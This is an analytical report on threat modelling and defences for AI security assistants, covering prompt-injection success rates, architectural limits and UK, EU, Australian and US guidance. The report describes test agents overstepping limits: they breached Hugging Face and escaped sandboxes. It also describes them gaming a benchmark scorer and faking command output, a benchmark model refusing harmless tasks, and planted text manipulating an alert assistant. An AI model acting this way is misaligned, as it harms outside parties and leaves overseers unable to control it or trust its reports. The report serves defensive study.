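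The zero for GPT-5.5 comes from a fixed set of attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading it as general resistance. They cite a large test in which adaptive attackers had some success against every leading model included. Attackers who adjust their wording to a filter or a trained model generally succeed much more often than fixed test sets suggest. Progress is also uneven across models. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded about 7 to 9% of the time against an undefended GPT-5.4-mini, but 35 to 50% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash.

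Even a low attack success rate can be too high when attempts take almost no effort. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison distrusts products that promise to catch 95% of attacks, because the attacker can keep looking for the other 5%. Fable 5's rate of 1.5% would give an attacker about an even chance of at least one success in 46 independent attempts. Real attempts are not fully independent, since an email that fails once will often fail again, but an attacker can send a different version to each employee.

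Training a model to be cautious can also reduce the number of useful tasks it completes, just as a restrictive design can. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks in the multi-agent version of AgentDojo, perhaps because the benchmark resembled an attack. The refusals may be specific to that benchmark.

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, argue that training can never provide a guarantee. Instructions and untrusted text reach the model in one stream, so an attacker can imitate any marker of where a passage came from. A model or filter that judges passages by their content can therefore always misjudge some of them. They conclude that ordinary software outside the model must decide which actions to allow.

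The reasoning is sound, but its tone overstates the result. It proves only that the chance of a successful attack is above zero, which would be true even if the chance were one in a billion. The practical case for external limits depends on measured rates of successful attacks, and on the fact that nobody can yet show that a rate will stay low against new attacks. Bhattarai and Vu also restrict their claim to forbidden actions, so it doesn't cover a harmful message sent in a permitted email.

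In tests, limits enforced outside the model mostly worked better. Kairos, which enforces its rules where the agent meets other systems, cut the attack success rate on open-ended tasks from 37.8% for an undefended agent to 1.7%. Defences that only changed the prompt lowered the rate by at most 10.2 percentage points. With Kairos, the agent completed nearly as many ordinary tasks as without it (51.7% against 53.3%), so strong protection need not reduce task completion as much as CaMeL does. Under attack, however, the agent completed only 37.1% of its tasks with Kairos, compared with 55.5% without it.

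A later BSI guide covers attacks that hide instructions in ordinary content. According to The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats*, BSI recommends filters, careful prompts and organisational measures, but warns that no single solution is complete.

The best defence depends on the asset, and for the confidentiality of company files the main defence should be limits outside the model. A browser that never loads outside content in an answer will not leak a secret that way, however persuasive the email. The same limit applies to an agent that oversteps its task without an attacker. When someone finds a gap in such a rule, as Aim Labs did in Microsoft's list of approved sites, engineers can close it and test the fix. They cannot fix a classifier that misses a malicious email in the same way, because after further training it may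 still miss a slightly different one.

External limits on the assistant do less to protect the integrity of its verdicts, because they can't make it judge an alert correctly. Better models and filters matter more for that. A defence team could therefore block all of the alert assistant's outside connections immediately, at little cost, and spend most of its testing budget on false verdicts.

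## The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI agents and threat models without an attacker

Blocking an agent's outside connections protects data only if the agent can't get around the block. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got around such a block and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No outsider had deceived the agents, and nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack the company. A threat model limited to hostile people would not have covered this danger.

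The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a weakness in a program into a working attack. An agent proves it has succeeded by submitting a "flag", a secret code that the attack should uncover. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that each agent ran in an isolated environment without direct internet access but could install software through a shared internal package store. The company had turned off the filters that stop its public models from doing dangerous cyber work, to measure the agents' full ability.

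### How the attack grew

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), of the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and recorded reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they trace the attack to tasks that agents could not complete as instructed.

On 8 July, one agent concluded that the weakness in its program could never reveal the flag. It noticed that other agents were using the same package store and left a message there asking for ideas. Others found the message and joined in. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on a highly persistent research model that OpenAI never intended to release,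 and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

Within hours, the agents worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They held off submitting flags because a published paper on ExploitGym had led them to expect a scorer that would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained by cheating. OpenAI's scorer did not read transcripts, so the agents could have received full marks immediately. Instead, they spent days trying to deceive a check that did not exist, and attacked Hugging Face largely to find out how the scorer worked.

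The agents exploited flaws in Hugging Face's systems and used company credentials they had found exposed on the internet. They ran commands on 41 of its production servers, gained administrator-level access to part of its computing infrastructure, obtained internal credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company replaced the affected credentials, tightened its controls and informed law enforcement.

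Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not initially know its own agents were responsible. When Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents only on 20 July.

### What the agents were after

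Wijk and colleagues analysed the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60 of them, and finding solutions or records for about 30. OpenAI's report puts more weight on the search for solutions. A team whose threat model expects agents to steal answers will protect the answer key and may neglect the scoring code.

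The outside investigators' evidence is more detailed but has weaknesses. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, did the classifying, and the investigators had no time to check its work closely. OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered, and its agreement with the investigators left out the effectiveness of its safeguards.

The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them did. A few agents showed some restraint. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data. But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main attack joined it, so a designer can't rely on agents'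 own restraint as a control.

OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as any other to come up there.

### Earlier warnings and the events of 19 July

OpenAI had received warnings. In May, agents in training had already used the package store to leave one another notes, and an internal team saw some of this. On 26 June, agents obtained administrator access to the store. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day, and the staff on call traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but said there was no need to stop it. The agents' heavy use knocked the store offline on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the route the agents had used and resumed the tests on 7 July, but a new message board appeared the next day.

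The alarm on 27 June worked, but the decision to let the run continue was wrong. OpenAI now expects staff to pause a run if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alarm is false, and a rule like this would have stopped the June run. OpenAI also calculates that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. It already knew what to look for when it made that calculation, so the monitoring may work less well against a new kind of misbehaviour.

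In a separate series of events on 19 July, agents broke out of their isolated environment, took control of the machine it ran on and moved through connected research systems. In another run that day, agents based on a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in the package store and used it to create a new administrator credential. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure and reached credentials for several internal systems. OpenAI states that these events played no part in the attack on Hugging Face and that the incident did not affect customer data. The outside investigation did not cover anything after 13 July, so this part relies on OpenAI's account.

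OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier that needed a rare combination of circumstances. Its scale was unusual, but agents have shown the same underlying behaviour elsewhere. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes that, according to METR, Anthropic has reported agents escaping their test environments to cheat. METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

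### Assets that an inventory would have missed

| Asset | What the agents did to it | Would an ordinary inventory include it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research computers | Took administrator control of parts of them | Yes |
| The scoring code | Learned part of the command that starts it, and looked for ways to deceive it | Perhaps, as one program among many |
| Hugging Face's platform | Ran commands, took credentials and copied code | No, because OpenAI does not own it |
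| The validity of the test | Found a way to produce the right flag without solving the task | No, because it is a quality of a result |

In ISSRM, the validity of the test is a business asset because OpenAI uses the results to decide what safeguards a model needs. The scoring code and the computers are system assets that support it. An inventory of equipment would list the servers but not the validity of the test, just as it would leave out the alert assistant's verdict.

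The record of what the agents did also belongs on the list of assets to protect. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts in which an agent had faked the result of a command. All the fakes they found were small, obvious tests of the technique, but larger fakes could have misled anyone who later relied on the transcripts, including the investigators.

Hugging Face's platform is harder to fit into ISSRM, which limits business assets to those that belong to the organisation's own mission. A break-in at another company causes OpenAI little direct loss, so counting only OpenAI's losses would put the risk near zero. A better inventory lists everything the system could damage, whoever owns it, and values each asset by its owner's loss.

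A longer inventory would have helped only if someone had also considered what the agents could do to each item. OpenAI ran the package store and treated it as a place where agents fetched software. On Intel's scale, the agents could also contribute to it, and other agents could read what they added. The agents built the message board in May with shared credentials that OpenAI had given them, so they did not need a flaw in the store.

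### Listing the agent as a source of harm

OWASP calls a related design fault "excessive agency" and traces it to agents having more functions or broader permissions than they need, or too much freedom to act without approval. Its separate list of risks for agents includes insecure communication between agents and "rogue agents" that depart from their intended purpose. These lists are useful reminders, particularly since none of the three methods that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues tried produced a threat under excessive agency. But a general list doesn't identify which of a company's assets an agent could damage.

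A team can add the agent to its list of threat sources, alongside intruders and dishonest employees, and record what the agent could do to each asset. The team doesn't have to predict why the agent would do it. A test designer probably wouldn't have guessed that agents would attack another company to learn about a scorer, but could have seen that the agents shared a store that had a route to the internet.

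The team does need some idea of how likely an agent is to compromise systems outside its task. OpenAI's findings suggest that this is more likely when the task is impossible and when the agent can work on it for a long time. A designer can address both conditions by limiting how long the agent runs and letting it report that it can't finish. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, agents compromised outside systems less than a hundredth as often when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its public coding product. However, the company ran these tests itself, on one kind of task.

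### An agent that can isolate machines and block accounts

Suppose the defence team extends its alert assistant into an agent that can respond to attacks by disconnecting a machine from the network, blocking an account or reinstalling a machine. The team judges each tool by the worst action it permits and marks irreversible actions.

| Tool | Worst action it permits | Can the team undo it? | Possible limit |
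|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a machine | Cuts off the payment servers, or the server that collects the logs | It can reconnect them, but lost sales and missing logs do not come back | Acts alone on up to ten laptops an hour; asks a person about servers |
| Block an account | Locks out the administrators who could stop the agent | Only if somebody else still has access | Acts alone on ordinary accounts; can never block emergency accounts |
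| Reinstall a machine | Destroys unsaved work and evidence of the break-in | No, unless a copy exists | Always asks a person, after copying the disk |

Ordinary code outside the agent has to enforce these limits, including the hourly count, so that they apply whether the agent makes a mistake, pursues its goal too far or follows text planted by an intruder. For example, an intruder who wants to stop a company's sales could fake signs of infection on the payment servers so that the defensive agent disconnects them.

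How much the agent should do alone depends on the cost of waiting as well as the cost of a mistake. Let p be the chance that an alert is real, D the extra damage if the agent waits for a person, and W the cost of isolating a healthy machine. On average, acting at once is better if

p × D > (1 − p) × W, which means p > W / (W + D).

In an invented example, isolating a healthy laptop costs €200 in lost work, and waiting ten minutes during a real attack costs €5,000. The agent should isolate the laptop at once if the alert is more than about 4% likely to be real (200 / 5,200). For a payment server, a needless isolation costs €50,000 and a ten-minute wait during an attack costs €100,000, so the threshold is about 33%.

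A more critical machine raises both costs, so its importance alone doesn't determine how much freedom the agent should have. That also depends on how quickly an analyst responds. If an analyst can decide about the payment server in two minutes, reducing the cost of waiting to €20,000, the threshold rises to 71%. The company might therefore reasonably give the agent more freedom at night, when analysts take longer to respond.

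The formula covers one machine at a time and leaves out repeated mistakes. An agent that misreads a routine software update as an infection could isolate 400 laptops within minutes, costing €80,000. The limit of ten isolations an hour would keep the first hour's cost to €2,000. It would also slow the response to a real outbreak, so a person should be able to lift it.

The diagram needs a trust boundary wherever one agent can write something that another reads. If one agent judges alerts and another responds to them, they may communicate through tickets, incident notes or even file names. The responding agent should treat a ticket as evidence to check, and the code around it should apply the same limits whoever wrote the ticket. The diagram should include unofficial channels as well as the official one. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate through a dedicated tool, and it believes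 this training led them to improvise other channels when the tool was absent. Giving each agent its own storage and credentials would close many of these channels.

A defensive agent could also face an impossible task, such as clearing alerts that a faulty sensor keeps raising. The team should give the agent a permitted alternative to disconnecting the sensor, such as handing the alert to a person with a note that it could not find the cause.

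### A test in a model factory

Factories face this choice in an acute form, because both an attack and a mistaken response can halt production. Geyer and Schwab (2026), in *Risk-aware autonomous defence with generative AI*, a paper from the AI in Security and Defense workshop (AI4SD), present a defensive system called AIOD. It ties its responses to a risk assessment based on ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. An earlier German-language paper, Geyer and Schwab (2025), in *Autonome Cyberabwehr*, sets out the method:

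1. A language model receives logs or an alert and matches the event to an entry in the organisation's table of risks.
2. The entry leads to a written procedure and an action plan.
3. The model reads the technical documentation of the equipment and writes code to carry out the plan.
4. A check compares the code with a list of permitted operations, such as blocking a network address or quarantining a component. Only those operations run automatically.

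The procedures set out which actions the system may take alone and which need a person's approval. Its freedom to act therefore depends on a risk assessment that people made in advance, which is safer than relying on the model's own confidence. The 2025 method accounts for how critical a machine is only through that assessment. A company can treat malware on an office computer and malware on a production controller as different risks, with different procedures. But the method has no separate scale of criticality, so a company with a single entry for malware would give the system the same freedom in both cases.

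The list of permitted operations has a similar weakness. As Geyer and Schwab describe it, the list specifies actions but not targets. Quarantining a component might disconnect a spare laptop or stop a production line, depending on the component. A safer list would also specify the machines on which the system may use each operation.

The researchers tested the system in an isolated network modelled on an automated factory, using replayed events. They did 2,261 runs: 1,360 port scans (probes to see which services a machine offers), 461 malware infections, 300 harmless events and 140 checks against chance results. They simulated the malware with stand-ins based on EICAR, a harmless file that antivirus programs treat as malicious. The system contained port scans in under a minute and dealt with the simulated malware in under ten minutes. The longer responses included quarantining and reinstalling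 systems.

Of all the runs, 137 timed out. Geyer and Schwab report that the model identified the correct risk in the other 2,124. For the harmless events, the model never took an unnecessary defensive measure. It took no action in 278 runs, asked for human review in 7 and timed out in 15.

This is a promising result for a prototype, but it doesn't yet justify giving the system much freedom in a real factory. No wrong actions in 285 completed harmless runs is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 1%. At 3,000 harmless alerts a day, that could mean 30 needless interventions daily. The timeouts, which affected 6% of runs, are also a concern. The researchers attribute them to the system's inability to process several model requests in parallel, and a real attack often raises many alerts at once.

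Geyer and Schwab tested only two kinds of attack, both in the table of risks, and left attempts to deceive the model for later work. They found that the model sometimes devised a workable response when the written procedure gave no details. They see this as useful against unfamiliar attacks, but list the creative interpretation of vague policies among the problems that need human oversight. When a procedure leaves out details, the model decides what to do, so the people who write the procedures also set the limits of its authority.

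### When every action is permitted

A defensive agent could do serious harm without breaking any of these limits. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) makes this objection to security tests that look only for compromised resources. Penetration testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find out whether a real attacker could succeed. They usually define success as an outcome such as stealing a password, copying a database or taking control of a server.

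Allahbakhsh and colleagues describe an attack, much like those on the alert assistant, in which planted text gets a SOC assistant to downgrade a serious incident without the attacker stealing credentials or changing a database. They therefore propose treating a system as penetrated when an adversary can feasibly make its AI violate an operational objective.

Under their procedure, testers first write down the objective, for example that nobody may close a high-severity incident without an analyst's confirmation. They then work out which of the assistant's behaviours affect it, how an outsider could influence those behaviours and what would count as failure. They run the same alert many times with and without the planted text and report how often the assistant fails. The researchers also keep conventional tests of servers and credentials. They illustrate the procedure with the SOC example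 but report no trial of it.

The objection is strong against an inventory of equipment, but much weaker against an asset-centric method that counts information, processes and capabilities as assets. A team can list "serious incidents reach an analyst" as an objective that depends on the integrity of the verdict. It can also list authority, such as the power to isolate machines, which is valuable to both the company and an intruder, and record who can influence its use. The threat model for the alert assistant already listed both the verdict and the authority to close alerts, so it would have covered the researchers' example.

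Their definition also has a gap, because it requires an adversary. They class a failure without one as a model-quality problem, outside the scope of penetration testing. Their abstract does mention "agentic misalignment" as a route to penetration, but the definition doesn't cover an agent that oversteps its task unprompted. In the July incident, one could perhaps treat the first agents on the message board as adversaries that misled the later ones, but nobody misled the first agents.

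Listing objectives and authority as assets helps less when objectives conflict. A factory's operators want to contain attacks quickly and keep production running, but isolating a controller helps contain an attack and disrupts production. Listing both objectives doesn't establish which should take priority. Somebody has to compare the harm from each option, as in the calculation for the payment server, and accept that the answer will sometimes be wrong.

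Protecting an agent's authority also works better against intruders than against mistakes by the agent itself. A company can stop an intruder from stealing the agent's credential and can limit how often the agent uses it. But the agent is permitted to close alerts whether or not they point to a real attack, and only someone who knows about the attack can tell that closing a particular alert was a mistake. A control that always caught such mistakes would have to judge alerts better than the agent does.

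The reply also depends on foresight. A team could add "do no harm to other companies" to its list of assets, but an entry that broad would not point to any particular weakness, and a list of everything anyone cares about would not help the team decide where to look. Limiting the worst action each tool can take guards against some harms that nobody listed. Those limits failed in July because the agents found unknown flaws in the package store that was supposed to control their access. OpenAI plans to put several independent barriers around such agents so that one unknown flaw is no longer enough to let them out.

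## Government principles that require asset inventories and threat models

OpenAI's agents used a shared package store to exchange messages and reach the internet, although the company had treated it only as a place to fetch software. The *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), asks companies to record such connections in advance and calls for both an asset inventory and a threat model. The code became a European standard within a year.

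### Who must do what

The code is voluntary, but it follows the wording of technical standards, so a company that chooses to follow it must meet the provisions marked "shall" and can treat those marked "should" as recommendations. Its 13 principles cover five phases of a system's life.

| Phase | Principles |
|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Raise awareness of threats; 2. Design for security; 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks; 4. Enable human responsibility |
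| Secure development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets; 6. Secure infrastructure; 7. Secure the supply chain; 8. Document data, models and prompts; 9. Test and evaluate |
| Secure deployment | 10. Communicate with users and others affected |
| Secure maintenance | 11. Provide updates; 12. Monitor behaviour |
| Secure end of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly |

DSIT assigns most principles to particular roles. Developers create or adapt a model or system, system operators deploy it in their own infrastructure, and data custodians control who may use the data and keep it accurate. One organisation can hold several roles. The firm that makes the alert assistant is a developer, and the company that installs it is a system operator.

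The code is not meant for academics who build systems only for research and will never deploy them. OpenAI would not have qualified for this exception, but the July incident casts doubt on the reasoning behind it, because most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to release.

### Evaluating threats

Under Principle 3 of the code, developers and operators shall analyse threats to their systems and manage the risks. Their threat models should cover attacks specific to AI, such as data poisoning, model inversion (working out facts about the training data from a model's answers) and membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in that data). They shall repeat this work whenever they add or change a setting. Developers shall also manage the risk from functions the system does not need. Operators shall choose controls that match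 their risk tolerance, taking cost into account.

A developer that can't remove a threat shall tell operators about it so that they can include it in their own threat models, and the operators shall then tell users. This is the most useful provision for prompt injection, which no supplier can rule out.

Principle 3 does not mention prompt injection, which DSIT names only in the introduction, among the risks that distinguish AI from other software. The three attacks in Principle 3 all concern training data, so a company that built its threat model around them would miss the main danger to an assistant that handles security alerts.

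Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, the official guide to the code, fills this gap by applying the provisions to four cases: a chatbot built on a rented model, a fraud detector, a company that sells access to its own large model, and a small organisation that releases an open one. For the chatbot, the team maps the data flows and the threats to them, including threats to functions that nobody uses. If the model can read images but the chatbot needs only text, the team considers what an attacker could do with an image and blocks image input where possible. A defence team could likewise switch off web browsing in an alert assistant that doesn't need it, which would remove one way for attackers' text to reach the model.

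Sotiropoulos also rates the same threat differently according to how the company uses the chatbot. Indirect prompt injection is a high risk if the chatbot helps with recruitment but a low one if it summarises internal documents. This is asset-centric reasoning, because the attack stays the same and only the possible damage changes. But the low rating is justified only if outsiders cannot add text that the chatbot reads and its answers cannot carry data out. EchoLeak exploited both weaknesses in an assistant that summarised internal documents, with outsiders adding text by email.

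A provision under Principle 2 is more relevant to agents. It requires developers and operators to give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems and to assess the risk of those permissions. Sotiropoulos suggests listing every connection with its permissions and asking a security specialist what harm the system could do with them. The team should also ask what would happen if the system used its connections in the wrong order or for an unintended purpose. These questions don't assume an attacker, so they would also cover an assistant that handles alerts and could switch off a noisy sensor to shorten its queue.

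### Listing the assets

Under Principle 5, developers, operators and data custodians shall keep a comprehensive inventory of their assets, including how they depend on and connect to each other. They shall also be able to track versions of the assets, authenticate them and secure them. Operators shall adapt their disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI, and should make sure they can restore a known good state.

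Sotiropoulos lists a chatbot's versions, training datasets, software libraries, connections to outside services and RAG components. Only authorised staff can change the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model) or the documents the chatbot searches, and every change goes through a controlled release process. The company also backs up these items, and its recovery plan includes a way to turn off automatic answers while staff repair the system. If a SOC turned off its alert assistant, thousands of alerts a day would go straight to analysts, so the team should decide in advance which ones to read first.

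Nearly all these items are system assets in ISSRM's sense. DSIT does not define "asset", and the guide's general list covers datasets, models, software, hardware and configurations. A company could complete that list without recording the verdict or the authority to close an alert. The code also puts threat modelling in the design phase and the inventory in the development phase, and no provision requires a company to derive one from the other. The code therefore requires an inventory and a threat model, but not an asset-centric threat model. A company can connect the two by recording, beside each item, which business asset depends on it and what harm a failure would cause.

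### From British code to European standard

DSIT always intended the code to become an international standard through the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). In April 2025, ETSI (2025) announced a technical specification, TS 104 223, with the same 13 principles divided into 72 items that a company can track. ETSI adopted the text as a European Standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025 after a three-month approval procedure.

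ETSI's standard, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), repeats the British provisions almost word for word. Its main addition matches the code's roles to those in the EU's AI Act, under which developers can be "providers" and operators can be "deployers". Companion documents explain how to implement the provisions and assess whether a system conforms to them.

The final step changed the text's status more than its content. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish EN 304 223 as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting ones. Estonia's edition has been valid since 31 December 2025, according to the catalogue of the country's standards body (EVS, 2025).

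As of December 2026, EN 304 223 is a full European Standard, and the deadline for national adoption has passed. Companies can still choose whether to follow it, and no law appears to make it binding. The Estonian catalogue lists no directive or regulation for it, and ETSI does not state that following it satisfies the AI Act. A buyer and a supplier can make it binding by writing it into their contract.

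### Australian and American guidance

The British code applies to all AI systems, while advice published on 27 May 2026 by the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, specifically concerns AI in cyber defence. It suggests using AI at every stage of the work: to find unlisted devices from network records, work out how several minor weaknesses could combine into one serious attack, review source code, sort alerts, summarise incidents and plan the order in which to restore systems. Finding unlisted devices could help a company build the inventory that the British code requires.

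The Directorate wants basic security in place first, because AI cannot replace it. Organisations should then test each tool in their own environment, with messy data and malicious activity, and check that defensive work can continue if the tool fails. A person should approve actions that have a high impact or change a system's state. The AI should act alone only if the action is narrow, approved in advance and reversible.

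These rules suit an agent that isolates laptops better than one that closes alerts. Closing an alert changes its state, so on a strict reading a person would have to approve every closure, which is impractical at thousands of alerts a day. On a looser reading, the agent may act alone because anyone can reopen an alert. But analysts rarely reopen an alert they have no reason to doubt, and an intruder can do permanent damage in the meantime. A company should therefore consider whether it could reverse the resulting harm as well as the action.

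The advice also covers attacks on the AI itself. Buyers should count the model, its prompts and its tuning mechanisms as high-value assets, and ask how the vendor protects them from poisoning and malicious input. Organisations should add safeguards when they feed logs into an AI system, and keep a bill of materials that lists its models, data sources and outside services. The Directorate's example of a SOC is less careful. The organisation gradually gains confidence in a platform's ability to suppress false alarms, but the example doesn't mention anyone checking the suppressed alerts. Without those checks, the organisation could come to trust a platform that is hiding real intrusions.

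In the United States, NIST released a preliminary draft of its *Cybersecurity AI Profile* in December 2025 and planned to follow it with a fuller public draft in 2026. The profile applies the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI and covers both the protection of AI systems and their use in defence. One of its three focus areas covers the risks of bringing an AI system into an organisation, according to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*. NIST arranges the draft by security outcome, while DSIT assigns its principles to roles. A company that already uses NIST's framework could fit the profile into its existing work, but the British code makes it easier to see what a supplier owes a buyer.

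### A small company buys an alert assistant

A company with 80 employees that rents a ready-made alert assistant as an online service is a system operator under the British code, and probably also the data custodian for its own logs. The supplier is a developer. If the company later fine-tunes the model on its old alerts, it also becomes a developer and takes on further duties, such as documenting any public data it trains on.

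Sotiropoulos suggests lighter methods for small organisations, which can record risk assessments on a wiki page, draw the threat model in a free program from a reusable template, and send suppliers a short self-assessment checklist.

| Asset | What the company can record itself | What it needs from the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts and logs | Their sources, and which fields outsiders can write | Which fields reach the model, and whether it can tell who wrote them |
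| Incident notes and response guides | Who can edit them, and where the backups are | Where the search index is, and how to rebuild it |
| Verdicts and summaries | Who relies on them, and the loss if one is wrong | Whether the product records the evidence behind each verdict |
| Credential and authority to close alerts | What the assistant may read and change | Which functions the company can switch off |
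| Model and system prompt | The product's name and the company's own settings | The model's version, its training data and any changes to the prompt |
| Data held by the supplier | What the contract allows | Where the data is, who can see it and whether the supplier trains on it |

The threat model would include the dangers already described for the alert assistant: text planted in logs, poisoned reference documents, leaks through the output and an assistant that oversteps its task. If the company buys the product, the supplier may also pass on a model with a backdoor, or may replace the model after the company has tested it, in which case the test results no longer apply.

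An attacker may also be able to rent the same product and practise on it. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, describes a June 2026 case in which attackers used several AI agents to test malicious code against different security products.

The company can estimate the loss from each threat because it knows its own business, but it often can't estimate the likelihood on its own. For example, it needs to know where the training data came from to judge the chance of a backdoor, and it needs test results to judge the chance that a planted log entry will work. The code is uneven about what the supplier has to provide.

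| Information | Supplier's duty under the code |
|---|---|
| Threats the supplier could not remove | Shall tell the operator |
| How the supplier uses and stores the company's data | Shall tell the operator |
| Security updates | Shall notify the operator |
| Sources of the training data | Shall document them for public data, and should share the documentation |
| Results of security tests | Should share them |
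| Log of changes to the system prompt | Should keep one, and may share it |

A supplier can therefore meet every requirement and still keep its test results and training sources to itself. This leaves more work for the buyer, which must investigate the supplier, repeat evaluations of the model and test the system before using it. If the buyer chooses a poorly documented model, it must justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and add controls. Buying through a reseller is harder still, because DSIT considers firms that only sell models or components unlikely to be in scope. The buyer would need answers from the developer, with whom it may have no contract.

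A small customer can't force a large supplier to answer questions, but it can ask them before signing and go elsewhere if the answers are poor. The Australian Signals Directorate provides two lists of questions to ask. The questions cover what evidence the vendor has from real operations, how the product signals uncertainty, whether investigators can reconstruct a decision after an incident, and what happens when the AI fails.

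The company can also estimate one missing likelihood with a test that it could run in a few days. It could take 100 recorded attack alerts, add a believable cover story to each and count how many the assistant closes. If it closes none, the true rate is probably below about 3%. With the earlier invented figures, a 50% chance of an attempt and a loss of €2 million, the yearly risk would be at most about €30,000 (0.5 × 0.03 × €2,000,000). This limit holds only for cover stories like the ones tested and only until the supplier changes the model, but it is still better than leaving the likelihood blank.

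### The case for a voluntary minimum

Supporters of the code value a common minimum and clear duties. DSIT's *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI* reports 123 responses to its consultation, 80% of which supported the plan for a code and a standard. Support for each of the 12 principles in the draft ranged from 83% to 90%. The UK government's *Developers given new tools to boost cyber security in AI models* quotes Rosamund Powell of the Alan Turing Institute, who welcomed the code as practical help with risks that "often go unaddressed as developers race to deploy new capabilities". A shared text also saves work, because the company with 80 employees can ask about a numbered provision instead of writing its own questionnaire, and the supplier can prepare one answer for all its customers.

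Companies may treat the code as a checklist. A company can complete both an inventory and a threat model and still have weak safeguards, as Karagjaur's test of Mistral Small showed. The code partly addresses this by requiring tests before deployment and logs afterwards, but it sets no pass mark, so an assistant that closed a third of the attack alerts in a test would still meet the testing requirement.

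The code is voluntary because of the UK's general approach to AI, which Stevens & Bolton's *Government publishes Code of Practice for Cyber Security of AI* (2025) describes as encouraging innovation without restrictive legislation. However, the careless suppliers from whom buyers most need protection are the least likely to follow a voluntary code. Large customers could reduce this problem by requiring compliance in their contracts, which would also benefit small customers of the same suppliers.

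Slow updates are a smaller problem. ETSI refers readers to the 2023 edition of NIST's catalogue of attacks on machine learning. NIST has since published a 2025 edition, and in November 2026 it released a draft that focuses on attacks on agents (NIST, 2026). The provisions of EN 304 223 don't mention agents, but the rule about limiting a system's permissions and the duty to revisit the threat model when a setting changes still apply to them. General wording goes out of date more slowly than examples, and ETSI can keep the examples in a separate guide.

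There is still no good evidence that the code has changed what companies do or prevented any attacks. The consultation measured approval of a draft among people and organisations that chose to respond. National standards bodies have published the text, but that doesn't show that companies follow it. The code, its guide and the European standard contain no figures on uptake and no comparison of companies that follow the provisions with those that don't. Researchers could test the threat-modelling part cheaply by giving small companies a description of the same alert assistant, giving only some of them the code and guide as well, and comparing which serious threats each group finds.
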